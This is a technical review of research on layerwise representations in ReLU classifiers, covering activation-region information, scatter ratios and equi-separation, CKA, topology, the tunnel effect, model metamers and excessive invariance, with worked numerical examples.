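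The researchers trained 75 small ReLU networks on three data sets: two-dimensional data with seven classes, breast-cancer measurements, and MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. Across all networks, routing information on held-out data correlated with three existing estimates, at 0.91 for the estimate based on bins, 0.92 for the one based on clusters and 0.89 for the one based on nearest neighbours.

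This agreement shows that the counts are plausible, but it does not show that the region contains all the information in the representation. In narrow MNIST networks, routing information rose from about 0.95 bits in the first layer to 2.0 in the third, out of a possible 3.32, while the nearest-neighbour estimate of I(Y; T) stayed between 2.7 and 2.8. The difference between the two, which by the formula equals within-region information minus routing loss, was positive throughout, so the representations held label information that the regions alone did not. Part of the difference may be estimation error, because the nearest-neighbour method tends to overestimate information in low-dimensional representations.

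On the seven-class data, the routing estimate overtook the nearest-neighbour estimate by the fifth layer. The two methods have different errors, so the sign of a small difference between them is unreliable, and this result doesn't establish that mergers destroyed more label information than the positions within regions added.

The activation pattern up to the third layer includes the pattern up to the second, so it can't contain less information about the label. Routing information would never fall with depth even in a random network, so its rise with depth is not a sign of learning.

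### When almost every input has its own region

The counts fail when a network has too many regions for the sample. If every test image is alone in its region, the region identifies the image and therefore its label, so the estimate reaches its maximum whether or not the network has learned anything. The researchers call this *saturation* and monitor it by dividing the number of occupied regions by the number of samples. At the last hidden layer of three-layer MNIST networks, this ratio was 0.12 with seven units per layer, 0.74 with 15 and 0.95 with 25, even with 10,000 test images.

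Standard corrections for small samples did not help. When the ratio was above 0.9, one correction subtracted several bits and gave negative information, which is impossible. Three others left the estimate within 0.07 bits of the maximum.

The preprint groups regions with nearly the same matrix A, ignoring the constant c. Two regions go in the same group if the same last-layer units are on and the relative difference between their matrices is below a chosen tolerance. Grouping can only discard information, so the result is still a lower bound on routing information, apart from sampling error.

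The researchers tested this on MNIST images reduced to between 2 and 20 numbers. With at least ten numbers per image and a tolerance of 0.5, grouping had these effects:

| Units per layer | Distance below the maximum after grouping |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.27 to 0.43 bits |
| 25 | 0.03 to 0.07 bits |
| 50 | at most 0.004 bits |

The method has almost no effect in the widest networks, where saturation is worst, because nearly every region there has its own matrix. Raising the tolerance from 0.3 to 0.5 also changed some estimates by as much as 0.3 bits. So grouping still requires choosing a resolution, but for matrices instead of activations.

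Ignoring the constants also makes the groups a poor guide to convergence. For |x|, negative inputs have the matrix −1 and positive inputs have the matrix 1, so the method puts −2 and 2 in different groups even though both give the output 2. The opposite error occurs with a unit whose output is 0.1 for all negative inputs, rises between 0 and 1, and is 1.1 for all larger inputs. Both flat parts have the matrix 0, so the exact definition puts them in the same group although their outputs differ. If the label depends on which flat part an input is in, the representation separates the classes perfectly, but the groups don't distinguish them.

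A further problem, which sampling can't explain, is that routing information about the true labels can be high even when a network predicts them poorly. In a control experiment, the researchers randomly permuted the training labels of the seven-class data before training. Routing information about the true labels fell from 1.95 to 1.41 bits in a narrow network with three layers of five units. But a network with three layers of 25 units still had 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits, and 2.33 after grouping, although its accuracy on the true labels was only 15.9%.

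On this data set, no network had more than 0.41 occupied regions per sample, so the wide network did not give every point its own region. Each class occupies its own part of the plane, so any sufficiently fine division of the plane gives regions that mostly contain a single class. High routing information is therefore evidence of learning only if it clearly exceeds that of a comparable network with permuted labels.

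### How many regions training uses

Another approach is to count the regions a trained network has in part of its input space. Qi and colleagues counted them exactly for small networks with two or three inputs. Their algorithm starts in one region, crosses each of its boundaries to find the neighbouring regions, and continues until it finds no new ones inside a chosen square or cube.

In their main experiment, from June 2026, they gave random labels to random points in a square and trained a network with three layers of 32 units. They treated a task with more points as harder. Before training, the square contained about 1,150 regions. The counts after training are averages over five seeds.

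| Training points | Regions after 100 epochs | After 10,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,219 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,511 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,288 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,457 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 289 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 | 68 | 41 |

The number of regions rises as the training set grows to 500 points, then falls steeply. With 10,000 points, the network fails to form a useful decision boundary. Qi and colleagues call the fall *expressivity saturation* because the architecture could still produce as many regions as before.

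An epoch with more points contains more training steps, but the difference remains when the number of steps is similar. With batches of 32, the network trained on 200 points had 2,436 regions after about 350,000 steps (50,000 epochs). The network trained on 10,000 points had 44 regions after about 313,000 steps (its first 1,000 epochs).

The choice of optimizer matters more than Qi and colleagues suggest. They repeated the 5,000-point experiment with a different initialization and, separately, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam. After 10,000 epochs, the network had 579 regions with the different initialization and 962 with SGD, compared with 452 in the original setting. Qi and colleagues place all three results in the collapsed regime, but 962 is only about 16% below the number before training.

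With three inputs, the effect was milder over the 100 epochs tested. A network with 32 units per layer fell from about 12,700 regions to 12,200 with 10,000 points and to 6,200 with 100,000. A network with 16 units per layer gained regions with up to 50,000 points and lost them with 70,000 or more.

Random labels make it hard to interpret these results as an effect of difficulty. A small network needs many boundaries to memorize the points when it can. But when there are far too many points to memorize, the labels in any neighbourhood average out, so the best available prediction is nearly constant, and a constant prediction needs no boundaries. The fall could therefore be due to the labels having no pattern, and a difficult task with a real pattern might have the opposite effect.

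In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues used tasks that did require a known number of pieces. They trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce functions of one variable made of straight segments. For four segments, their theorem only rules out networks with fewer than two hidden units in total, but the smallest network that succeeded had 108. No network succeeded with 24 or 32 segments, even with 192 units. The theorem's minimum is therefore a poor estimate of how large a network must be for training to succeed.

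### Equal patterns and equal representations

The number of patterns can also change without any change in accuracy. In *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, Picchiotti and Gori (2021) trained a network on ten yes/no inputs, of which only the first three mattered. If the third was "yes", the correct answer was the value of the first, and otherwise it was the value of the second. The network had four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second.

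When the training objective included a penalty on activations, the network solved the task with three activation patterns. One pattern, with all units off, covered every "no" answer. The other two corresponded to the two ways of getting a "yes", and the affine map for each ignored the input that was irrelevant in that case. Without the penalty, the network gave the same final answers but used eight patterns, one for each combination of the three relevant inputs. Picchiotti and Gori call this a less abstract solution.

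Two inputs with the same activation pattern go through the same affine map, so the difference between their representations is A(x − y), where A is the map's matrix. This difference is zero when every unit in a layer is off, but it can also be large. In the small network, the inputs 2 and 3 lie in the same region and share the pattern 1, 0, 1. The Hamming distance between their patterns is therefore zero, but the network maps them to 20 and 40.

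Inputs with different patterns may go through different maps and still reach the same point, as −3 and 3 do. They may also go through the same map, as −0.5 and 0.5 do. A unit that switches on or off has no effect on a later layer if the total weight connecting it to that layer is zero, and hardly any effect if the weight is tiny. A Hamming distance counts that unit as much as one that changes the whole output.

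## What distance and shape measurements show in trained classifiers

Activation patterns show which units are on, but not how far apart two representations are. In a trained classifier, these distances should depend on the labels, because the network must give inputs of the same class roughly the same output. Researchers have measured this in several ways and disagree about how much each layer contributes. Some found steady progress at every layer, while others found that the last layers hardly improve the classification.

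### Spread within and between classes

A *scatter ratio* divides the spread within classes by the spread between them. The within-class spread is the average squared distance from each representation to its class mean. The between-class spread is the average squared distance from the class means to the overall mean, with each class weighted by its size. Suppose a layer maps one class to 1 and 3 and another to 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8 and the overall mean is 5, so the within-class spread is 1, the between-class spread is 9 and the ratio is 1/9. Multiplying all outputs by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so it needs no separate reference scale.

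With more than one dimension, there are two versions. The *total ratio* divides the within-class spread in all directions by the between-class spread in all directions. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, use the logarithm of this version. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use a *directional ratio*,

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺).

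The matrices S_w and S_b describe the within-class and between-class spread in every direction, and the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The pseudoinverse S_b⁺ inverts S_b along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. Within-class spread perpendicular to the differences between class means therefore does not affect D.

The one-dimensional example from the section on moving inputs apart shows how much this matters. One class fills the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and the other fills the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. If the classes are equally large and evenly spread, the ratios are as follows:

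| Stage | Total ratio | Directional ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | undefined | undefined |
| After the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| After adding the two outputs | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Neither ratio is meaningful at the input, because both class means are 0 even though there is a gap between the classes. The ReLU layer makes the classes linearly separable, but the total ratio is still 3.2 because the outer class lies along both arms of a right angle. Adding the outputs merges −x and x by laying one arm on top of the other, which lowers the total ratio by a factor of 24. The directional ratio doesn't measure this merging, because the two arms differ in a direction perpendicular to the line between the class means.

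A high total ratio also doesn't mean that classes are hard to separate. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) includes a toy data set in which one class is three times as spread out vertically as horizontally. The data set's scatter measure is 0.75, but its indicator of linear separability is 0.22. Values near zero on either measure mean well-separated classes.

### Equal steps at every layer

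He and Su trained fully connected ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using three different optimizers. In each network, the directional ratio fell by roughly the same factor ρ at every layer, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρˡD₀.

They call this the *law of equi-separation*. In the 20-layer network trained with the Adam optimizer, ρ was 0.818, so the ratio halved about every three and a half layers. At the last hidden layer, it was about 2% of its value at the input.

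The correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1 in all nine networks. However, a correlation is a weak test of whether log D falls by the same amount at each layer. If the layers of an 8-layer network alternated between a small decrease and one twice as large, the correlation would still be −0.997. A 4-layer network also provides only four points for calculating the correlation.

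The pattern develops during training. At initialization, the ratio may even rise with depth, which fits the behavior of random ReLU layers. Early in training, the first layers improve the most, and the later ones catch up. In a 20-layer network, the law began to appear after 100 epochs and became clearer up to epoch 600, the last one shown. He and Su also found the law in the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG. In residual networks, it held only when they counted a block of two or three layers as one step.

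The law has limits, some of which He and Su point out. They measured it on training data, in networks trained until they fit that data closely, so it doesn't describe how the layers treat new inputs. It did not appear in networks without batch normalization. In a March 2023 draft, they also reported that it did not seem to hold for the language model BERT.

He and Su argue that multiplying D by the same factor at every layer makes a network robust. Suppose two layers together multiply D by 0.25, and a change in the weights adds 0.01 to each layer's factor. The product rises to 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.2601 if both factors were 0.5, and to 0.26 × 1.01 = 0.2626 if they were 0.25 and 1. Equal factors are guaranteed to give the smallest change only if the disturbance is the same size at every layer, which He and Su acknowledge is improbable in practice.

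He and Su also compared two networks with about the same training loss and accuracy. The one that followed the law had a test accuracy of 23.85%, compared with 19.67% for the other. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of networks that both performed poorly. They add that some networks with good test performance don't follow the law.

### Why the steps are often unequal

Shi and colleagues call the law "brittle" and write that just as many networks break it as follow it. They trained networks on MNIST, varying the nonlinearity of the activation function and the amount of randomness in training. They controlled nonlinearity through the negative slope of leaky ReLU, from 1 (a linear network) to 0 (ordinary ReLU). To increase randomness, they corrupted data and labels, raised the learning rate, used smaller batches, or increased *dropout*, which switches off units at random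 during training.

All four sources of randomness had the same effect. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the last layers lowered the total ratio the most. With more noise, all layers lowered it about equally, and with still more, the first layers lowered it the most. A ReLU network with seven hidden layers could show any of the three patterns, depending on its training settings. The same was true for convolutional networks and for CIFAR-10.

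Shi and colleagues explain this with a mechanical model, in which a force pulls on one end of a chain of blocks and springs. Each spring represents a layer, and its extension represents how much that layer lowers the logarithm of the ratio. Without friction, the springs stretch equally. Friction holds the blocks back, so each spring stretches by μ/k more than the one before it, where μ is the friction and k is the stiffness of the springs. If eight springs stretch by a total of 8 and μ/k is 0.1, the first stretches by 0.65 and the last by 1.35.

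Very strong noise shakes the blocks loose, and the difference in stretch between neighbouring springs becomes (μ − μ′)/(2k), where μ′ is the friction against moving backwards. If μ′/k is 0.2, the difference is −0.05, and the first spring now stretches most, by 1.175 compared with 0.825 for the last. In the analogy, friction represents the nonlinearity's effect on the gradients. Shi and colleagues argue that μ′ should be larger than μ because noise builds up from layer to layer and is greatest in the deepest ones.

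The model reproduces the order of the three patterns, but its friction values are chosen freely rather than taken from a network's weights. It is therefore better evidence that a simple competition could produce the patterns than that this particular competition does.

Test accuracy was highest where the layers contributed about equally to separating the classes. In one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the last layers did most of the separation before dropout was added. Dropout made the layers' contributions more equal and improved accuracy. But dropout is a standard way to reduce overfitting, so it could have improved accuracy for that reason alone.

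### What the proofs cover

The mathematical proofs mostly concern *deep linear networks*, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Such a network computes a single linear map, but training still determines what each layer contributes to it.

A short calculation shows why they might share it equally. Suppose that each class has n training inputs, and that all inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The mean of a class then has length 1/√n. The network has to map it to a label vector of length 1, so it must stretch the class mean by a factor of √n. If L layers share this task equally, each stretches it by n^(1/(2L)). Differences within a class must disappear by the output, and each hidden layer multiplies them by a small factor ε, which is the scale of the initial weights. Since the total ratio uses squared distances, each hidden layer multiplies it by about

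ε²/n^(1/L).

With 1,000 inputs per class, ten layers and ε = 0.3, this factor is about 0.045.

Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved part of this in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*. They showed that training without weight decay from scaled orthogonal matrices changes only a small part of each weight matrix and leaves the remaining directions at their initial scale. For K classes of perpendicular inputs, each layer then multiplies the total ratio by at most 2(√K + 1)ε². When this limit is below 1, the ratio must fall at every layer, though not necessarily in equal steps. In their experiments, both linear and ReLU networks with 6, 8 and 10 layers showed nearly equal steps. However, they used five classes and ε = 0.5, which gives a limit of 1.6, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the ratio falls. The experiments therefore mainly add evidence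 for cases the theorem doesn't cover.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a lower limit in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*. With both limits, the factor at every hidden layer after the first must be close to ε²/n^(1/L) when the classes and the number of layers are large. At the first layer, where the upper limit is twice as high, the factor could be up to about twice that value. The proof assumes that the inputs are nearly perpendicular and have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. It also assumes the trained weights have a particular form, in which the layers share the stretching almost equally. Wang and colleagues give theoretical and experimental reasons to expect this form after suitable initialization, but infinitely many other solutions fit the training data equally well.

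They also describe a pattern for *discrimination*, defined as one minus the largest cosine between any two class means, so it equals 1 when the closest two class means are perpendicular. According to their abstract, compression within classes is geometric, with a constant factor per layer, while discrimination between classes grows linearly, by a constant amount per layer.

The theorem supports only the first of these claims. For discrimination, it proves a lower limit that rises linearly, but the actual value can be far above it. For example, with ten classes, ten layers, very many inputs per class, and inputs so nearly perpendicular that the paper's parameter θ is 0.01, the limit rises only from 0.42 at the first layer to 0.68 at the ninth, even with perfectly balanced weights. But the class means of such inputs are almost perpendicular from the start, with a discrimination of at least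 0.999. The limit's rise therefore doesn't imply that the classes move apart. Wang and colleagues do report a roughly linear rise in their experiments, with both linear and ReLU networks.

Linear networks also lack the ability that makes ReLU layers useful, which is making classes linearly separable. The theorem's assumptions ensure that the inputs are already separable. Wang and colleagues therefore present their theory as a model of a network's later layers. To support this, they trained a 7-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 and compared it with a hybrid of three ReLU layers and four linear ones. In both, the early layers made the training data almost linearly separable, and the later ones compressed the classes. This shows that linear layers can replace the later ReLU layers, but not that both compress the classes in the same way.

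Wang and colleagues mention follow-up proofs for hybrid networks that end in at least two linear layers, and for ReLU networks with two or three layers. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) returns to linear networks. For deep networks made entirely of ReLU layers, the law of equal steps has so far been shown only in experiments.

### Stretching around a single input

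The singular values of the local matrix A measure how much a network stretches or shrinks small differences around one input. In a deep linear network, this matrix is the same for every input, so the theory of Wang and colleagues also predicts its singular values. After five of the ten layers in the example above, differences along the directions that distinguish the classes have grown by a factor of 5.6, while differences along most other directions have shrunk to 0.2% of their original size.

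The wider convolutional network that Behrmann and colleagues examined had a similar imbalance over its first layers. But they measured it without using class labels, so it isn't known whether the stretched directions distinguished the classes.

In a nonlinear network, local singular values also reveal little about inputs that are far apart, because large effects between them can cancel, as they do for −3 and 3 in the small network. Scatter ratios average over whole classes, so they can hide a few inputs around which the network is very sensitive.

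### Nearest neighbours

*Evaluation of Dataflow through layers of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses a measure called the *separation index*, which doesn't depend on class means. The index at each layer is the share of inputs whose nearest neighbour has the same label. A stricter version of order r counts an input only if all of its r nearest neighbours share its label. If each neighbour independently had a 90% chance of sharing the label, the index would be 0.9 at order 1 but only about 0.35 at order 10.

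The index works even when a class consists of several pieces. In the example with the inner and outer intervals, where the scatter ratios were undefined, the index is 1 at the input if the sample is dense enough, because every point's nearest neighbour lies in the same interval. The index uses only the order of distances, so rescaling a layer does not change it and a few extreme points hardly affect it.

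For the same reason, the index can't measure how close the members of a class are to each other. Once it reaches 1, a layer could shrink every class to a point without changing the index. The index also depends on how many inputs researchers sample, because an input's nearest neighbour is more likely to come from another class when the sample is sparse. With many dimensions, small disturbances can change which neighbour is nearest because the distances can be nearly equal. For example, distances between independent normally distributed vectors with 1,000 entries typically differ from their average by only about 2%.

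### Similarity matrices

Another approach, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares whole layers. At each layer, researchers subtract the mean representation and compute the inner product of every pair of inputs' representations, which gives a matrix with one row and one column per input. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two layers' matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if the layers arrange the inputs in the same way apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no unit in one layer is correlated with any unit in the other across those inputs.

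In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues applied CKA to a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. The representations changed considerably across the early layers, while those in the later layers closely resembled each other.

The CKA between two layers can be high even when the second removes all the variation within each class. Suppose two equally large classes have means at a distance of 1 on either side of the centre, with a within-class spread of 0.2 along one perpendicular direction. If the next layer removes this spread, each class collapses to a point, but the CKA between the two layers is still 0.98 because the differences between the classes dominate both matrices.

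Outliers can dominate centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two layers' representations are. For example, if two layers have one unit each, and 100 inputs have values of 1 or −1 that are unrelated between the layers, the CKA is 0. Adding a single input with a value of 30 in both layers raises it to 0.81.

The number of units also matters, because CKA tends to be too high when layers have more units than there are inputs. For two unrelated random layers with 1,000 units each, the standard formula gives about 0.91 on 100 inputs. In wide layers, every input is nearly perpendicular to every other, so the two layers' similarity matrices look alike whatever the layers compute. Comparing a CKA value with the value for random layers of the same size, on the same number of inputs, exposes this problem, and corrected estimators also exist.

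### How many dimensions the data occupy

The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of representations is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within it. A curved line has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many dimensions it bends through. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues cite two 2019 studies, one by Ansuini and colleagues and one by Recanatesi and colleagues, that measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of trained networks. Both found that it rises with depth and then falls.

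A piecewise-affine layer can raise the dimension measured at a particular scale, even though it applies one affine map to each piece of the data and an affine map can't increase the number of dimensions. For example, an estimator with a coarse resolution measures a strip 1 unit long and 0.02 wide as one-dimensional. If a layer stretches the strip's width fivefold, the same estimator may measure it as two-dimensional. Tightly packed creases can have a similar effect, because a line that folds back and forth often enough looks like a surface at a coarse resolution.

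Masarczyk and colleagues measured a simpler quantity, the *numerical rank*. They counted the principal directions along which the variance of the representations was more than a thousandth of the largest. Unlike intrinsic dimension, the numerical rank rises when a layer bends the data. For example, the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) turn a line into a right angle, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a rank of 2.

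In the later layers of the fully connected and VGG networks, the rank fell to about the number of classes. We would expect this if only the class means remained, since ten class means span at most nine dimensions after subtracting the overall mean. In a 34-layer residual network, the rank rose sharply at layer 29, near the end of a stage, instead of falling steadily.

A lower rank doesn't prove that information is gone. A threshold of a thousandth of the largest variance corresponds to about 3% in distance, so the rank leaves out a direction along which the data spread only 2% as far as along the widest one. A later layer could still amplify the differences along that direction. The threshold is also relative to the widest direction, so if the spread grows there and stays the same in all other directions, the rank can fall although no distance has shrunk.

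### Pieces and holes

Topology describes the features of a shape that don't change when it is stretched or bent, such as its number of pieces and holes. *Betti numbers* count these features. The first, β₀, is the number of separate pieces, β₁ is the number of loops around a hole, and β₂ is the number of enclosed hollow spaces. A disc has one piece and no holes, a flat ring has one piece and one hole, and the surface of a ball has one piece and one hollow space.

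Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked Betti numbers, which count a shape's pieces and holes, through the layers of networks that separated two classes almost perfectly. In more than 10,000 experiments with simulated and real data, the Betti numbers of each class fell sharply, nearly always to those of a single piece without holes. In one example, the first class was five discs inside a square and the second was the rest of the square. As the data passed through a ReLU network with three units per layer, the first class went from five pieces to four, then two, then one.

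The first layers mainly changed distances and angles, and most of the topological simplification happened later. In shallower networks, even more of it happened in the last layers. Pieces and holes disappeared faster in ReLU networks than in tanh networks.

Naitzat and colleagues attribute the difference to how points merge. A continuous map with a continuous inverse, called a *homeomorphism*, can't change Betti numbers. To join two separate pieces or close a hole, a map must send different points to the same place, or so close together that a measurement can't tell them apart. ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so a layer can collapse a complicated part of the data to a single point by moving it to where every unit's input is negative. In exact arithmetic, tanh gives different inputs different outputs. On a computer, its output rounds to 1 when the input is large enough, and Naitzat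 and colleagues suggest that tanh networks simplify topology through such rounding errors.

This explanation has two gaps. The first is that rounding isn't the only way a tanh network can lose a hole, because a weight matrix can also remove one. A tanh layer is a homeomorphism only if its matrix keeps distinct data points distinct. A matrix that deletes one coordinate can flatten a ring into a line segment, whatever the activation function.

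The other gap is leaky ReLU, which simplified the data more slowly than ReLU but faster than tanh. Leaky ReLU and tanh both have continuous inverses, so neither merges distinct points, and merging can't explain why leaky ReLU was faster. The matrices or the distances must contribute.

Distances also matter because of how researchers estimate Betti numbers. They have only a sample of points, so they connect those closer together than a chosen distance and count the pieces and holes in the resulting shape. If the chosen distance is 0.5, two clusters 2 units apart count as two pieces. If a layer brings them within 0.4 units, they count as one, even though no points have merged. A fall in the estimated Betti numbers is therefore evidence that points have moved closer together, but not necessarily that they have merged.

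A classifier can separate classes without simplifying the shape of its data. Suppose a layer copies the two coordinates of the disc and the ring and adds a third that grows with distance from the centre. A flat boundary can then separate the classes, although the ring still has its hole. If the network ends in a single output number, the hole must disappear there, because any connected set of numbers is an interval, which has no hole. The layer where the simplification happens is therefore more informative than the final result, since a network that simplifies the data several layers before the output does so earlier than the output requires.

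### When the last layers add little accuracy

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on one layer's representations, usually without changing the network. Its accuracy shows how well a flat boundary can separate the classes at that layer. Masarczyk and colleagues attached probes to every layer of several image classifiers and found that probe accuracy often stopped improving well before the final layer. They call the layers up to this point the *extractor* and the remaining ones the *tunnel*.

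The next table gives the first layer at which a probe reached 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and the other two data sets have ten.

| Network | Data | 95% of final accuracy | 98% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
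| Residual, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| Residual, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |
| Residual, 34 layers | CINIC-10 | layer 17 | layer 17 |

The split is clear in the VGG networks, where more than half the layers belong to the tunnel. It is less clear in the residual network trained on CIFAR-10, because raising the threshold from 95% to 98% moves the start of the tunnel by nine layers. When trained on 100 classes, the same architecture has hardly any tunnel.

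At first sight, this contradicts the law of equal steps. But accuracy and scatter ratios respond to different things. Suppose two classes have normally distributed values with means of −1 and 1, and each layer multiplies the scatter ratio by 0.818, as in He and Su's 20-layer network. It then takes about seven layers to reduce the ratio to a quarter:

| Layers passed | Scatter ratio | Errors of the best threshold |
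|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% |
| 7 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 14 | 0.06 | 0.003% |

The first seven layers remove most of the errors, and the next seven remove almost all the rest. A probe would reach 95% accuracy after about five layers, even though every later layer keeps pulling each class together at the same rate. This is consistent with measurements by Masarczyk and colleagues, which showed that in the tunnel of a VGG network, the spread within classes fell while the distance between class means grew.

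The tunnel resembles *neural collapse*, which researchers first described for the last hidden layer. In neural collapse, long training makes the representations within each class nearly identical and spaces the class means evenly. Harun (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, names collapse in intermediate layers as the likely cause of the tunnel.

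The findings on depth are harder to reconcile. Masarczyk and colleagues found that making a fully connected network deeper did not lengthen its extractor, so the tunnel still began at the fourth layer. In He and Su's experiments on Fashion-MNIST, however, the 20-layer networks ended with higher scatter ratios than the 8-layer ones. If both followed the law from the same starting value, each layer of the deeper network made at most 7/19, or 37%, as much progress on the logarithmic scale, so the classes should become separable at a later layer. The experiments used different data and settings, and Shi and colleagues showed that training noise can make early layers do more of the separation and late layers less. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure probe accuracy and scatter ratios in the same networks at several depths and noise levels.

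The tunnel lowers accuracy when the task changes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes on their layers to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, the probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy fell through the tunnel together with the numerical rank. This is probably because differences within the old classes can help distinguish the new ones, and the tunnel removes those differences. Networks that had learned fewer classes had longer tunnels and did worse on new classes.

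A less accurate probe doesn't show whether the tunnel has deleted these differences or only shrunk them. An invertible affine map preserves linear separability even when it shrinks some directions strongly, so an ideal probe would lose no accuracy. In practice, a probe needs large weights to use a strongly shrunk direction, and many training procedures reach large weights slowly or penalize them. Rescaling all directions to equal variance before training the probe would help distinguish the two cases.

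The tunnel is also still necessary after training. Its weights changed much less during training than the extractor's, but the network's performance fell considerably when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel to its initial weights. Harun nevertheless credits Masarczyk and colleagues, and earlier work on intermediate collapse, with showing that such layers could stay fixed during training. Both can be true because the earlier layers can adapt during training to a tunnel whose weights are fixed from the start. After a reset, however, the earlier layers still produce representations suited to the trained tunnel, and the random layers that replace it don't pass these on in a form the final classifier can use.

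## Input pairs built to match or differ inside a network

Scatter ratios, probes and similarity matrices describe how a layer represents the inputs in a data set. If the data set contains no pictures of static, they can't show whether the layer represents one in nearly the same way as a photograph of a cat. To find such pairs, researchers choose a layer and search for inputs whose representations there match or differ.

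### Two searches

Let f(x) be the chosen layer's representation of an input x. To look for convergence, researchers pick a target input t and adjust another input x to make

‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

as small as possible, where the double bars stand for length. To look for separation, they start from an input x and look for a small change δ that makes

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

as large as possible while ‖δ‖ stays within a limit ε. The weights stay fixed in both searches. At each step, a computer calculates how the distance at the layer depends on each entry of the input, then adjusts the input slightly.

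A successful search proves that at least one such pair exists, but it doesn't show how common such pairs are. A match is usually approximate, so a later layer might still amplify the remaining difference.

A failed search does not prove that no matching pair exists. Suppose we want an input that gives the same output as 3 in the small network from the first section, and we start at −0.5. The output is flat there, so the search has no slope to follow and never reaches −3, which gives exactly the same output as 3. To rule out a pair, we need a proof, such as one based on an injectivity condition for exact matches or a singular-value bound for separation.

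### Model metamers

In perception research, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built the equivalent for artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it over 24,000 steps until a layer's response nearly matched its response to a natural image or a speech recording. Flat stretches like the one around −0.5 made ReLU layers hard to match, so the researchers calculated the search direction as if the matched layer's ReLUs had a slope of 1 everywhere. In the small network, this change would let the search move from −0.5 to −3.

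They accepted a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the target and its representation was closer to the target's than chance would explain, based on a comparison with a million random pairs of training examples. These pairs provide a scale for judging whether two representations have approximately converged.

People then tried to recognize the metamers. For images, they chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had categorized 89% of natural images correctly. For speech, they chose from a list of 793 words.

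Metamers from early layers looked much like their targets. People recognized fewer metamers from later layers in all ten image networks and both speech networks, and their accuracy on images fell close to chance at the last layers. Many of these metamers looked or sounded like noise. The starting noise had a standard deviation of only 5% of the pixel range, too faint to hide a recognizable picture by itself.

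A classifier has to bring different pictures of cats together, but the task doesn't require it to put noise near them. If it did, networks trained for the same task should all group the same noise with cats. But other networks generally failed to recognize the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of this convergence is particular to each network.

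The test doesn't measure what share of all matching inputs people would fail to recognize, because the search doesn't sample those inputs evenly. A person may also have metamers that look meaningless to everyone else, but researchers can't run this search on a brain to find out.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced images with exactly matching class scores without a step-by-step search. They built an invertible network, which turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers. The first numbers are the class scores, one per class, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image with the same scores as the first.

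The new image had exactly the same scores as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it looked like the second image. The network was about as accurate as a 19-layer VGG network, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A step-by-step search on a 152-layer residual network, which isn't invertible, produced similar pairs.

Some images inevitably converge when a network reduces each one to 1,000 scores. Surprisingly, even images of completely different objects can have the same scores. Jacobsen and colleagues call this *excessive invariance*, meaning that the network ignores changes that matter to the task.

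They also tested the invertible network on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. It classified the data perfectly, but they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. Randomly drawn test points rarely include such cases, so the accuracy didn't reveal the problem. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one ignored, didn't make the same mistake. The full representation had therefore kept the information that separates the spheres, and the points converged only when the first classifier reduced that representation to class scores.

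Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every clue to it. If an animal's texture is enough to identify it in the training images, training does little to make the network use its shape as well. They propose an additional objective that penalizes information about the label in the ignored numbers.

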